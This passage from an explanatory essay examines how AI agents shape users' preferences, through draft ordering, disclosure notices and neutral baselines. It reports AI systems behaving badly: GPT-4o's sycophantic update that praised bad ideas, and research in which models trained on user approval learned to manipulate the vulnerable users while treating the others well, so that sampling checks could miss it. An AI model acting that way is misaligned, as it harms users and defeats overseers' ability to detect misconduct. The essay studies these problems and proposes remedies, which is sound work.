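The difference is plausible, but none of these studies compared a political opinion with an unformed taste. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers a partial comparison. People judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and they changed their answer in about a third of the cases where an AI disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. These were quick judgements about ambiguous pictures, and people had little reason to defend their first answer.

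The owner's dealings with the agent are also more like the open conversation than the covert campaign, since she asked for its drafts and will probably ask which page it recommends. A brief change of taste can have lasting results. If the owner likes W for an afternoon, she gets a waiting list, whereas a voter who leans the other way for a week may have nothing to vote on during that time.

### Training on approval

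An agent can learn to influence people without being told to if its training rewards the results. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF for language models resembles scoring an outcome by the preferences people end up with, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it has already affected them. A model can therefore earn a higher score by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

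OpenAI described a case of this in 2025. On 25 April, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

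Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, can preserve preferences as well as change them. If the owner says she wants P, a sycophantic agent praises her good sense and never mentions waiting lists. She gives the response a thumbs-up and settles on her first answer without having tested it.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied influence that looks more deliberate in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users, for instance by encouraging harmful behaviour, and to treat the others well. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss it.

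The researchers designed the simulated users to reward manipulation, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how common such results are. Filtering the training conversations with another model helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became more subtle.

### Varied drafts and disclosure

The simplest remedy is for the agent to show the owner both pages, equally polished and in random order, so that it doesn't consistently steer her in one direction. But it still chooses which two pages to show, and two attractive drafts may convince her that she needs an online booking page when a shared calendar would do. Bhat and colleagues point out that any writing assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to offer, even if it takes no side. Asking the owner what she wants before showing her any drafts helps only if she already has preferences.

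It can also disclose what it is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy while hiding its aim. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice that people saw was different:

| What people saw | Average change in attitude, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| No notice | 12.6 |
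| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the aim halved the effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to such notices, and that their accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that writes them.

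Disclosure may work less well when people are producing something with the system. Warnings before or after the task didn't reduce the influence of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing assistant, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning did help people in conversations. Perhaps people can argue with a claim more easily than with a suggestion that is already part of their own sentence.

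Disclosure is harder still when an agent learned to influence people through training on approval. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions, but nobody has told such an agent to promote W, so its developers would have to discover the tendency before they could disclose it.

### Influence compared with what?

Carroll and colleagues' measure of influence, like the one in Constructive Alignment, needs a baseline. They assume that some action amounts to doing nothing, but admit that it can be hard to identify in practice. If someone asks for a page, doing nothing could mean giving her no page, sending her a written description, or referring her to a human designer by phone number, and each would leave her with different preferences.

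Making an assistant neutral doesn't reliably stop it from influencing people's opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared voice assistants that argued for one side with one that tried not to steer people. On a scale from −5 to 5, the neutral assistant moved opinions by 0.37 compared with the control group. One of the two persuasive assistants moved them by 0.38 in the other direction, and the other moved them by 0.96.

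An agent that serves many studios can compare its own methods instead of using a neutral baseline. Suppose 60% of owners choose W when they see it first, but only 45% choose W when they see P first. The order then affects the choice of at least 15 owners in every 100, and the agent can tell each owner this and offer to show the pages again in the reverse order. The comparison can miss any bias that both orders share, as well as influences that cancel out, such as when seeing W first attracts some owners and puts off an equal number.

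Even a perfect baseline would only measure how much the system influenced the owner's preferences, not whether that influence was good for her. A large change may be what she needs if she would otherwise have kept believing, wrongly, that her classes rarely fill up.

### Endorsement on reflection

The remaining remedy is to allow whatever influence people would approve of if they thought about it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies this test to reliance. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not care to learn how to write it, so relying on Claude is fine unless they have said they want to improve their own skills. Under the constitution, Claude should also not manipulate people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses, and should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them.

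The test of discomfort suits an agent that knows it is influencing people. An agent that has only learned that attractive drafts get approved could describe its methods without discomfort, because it wouldn't recognise them as influence.

The system's influence can also produce the user's endorsement. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than continuing to encourage her. Alice ends up eating badly but sincerely content with both her diet and her assistant, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

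If the agent asks for approval in advance, it gives the earlier Alice authority over the later one, who may have good reasons to change her mind. But people can say in advance what *kinds* of influence they accept without predicting what they will want. The owner might tell the agent to show her things she hasn't asked for, to give her the real booking figures, and never to make one draft prettier than the other. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly represent such wishes, because its reward functions score what happens under each taste but not the change from one taste to another. They suggest adding this ability. The owner's instructions would still cover only the kinds of influence she had thought of, and after a year with the agent she might want to revise them, partly because of what it had shown her.
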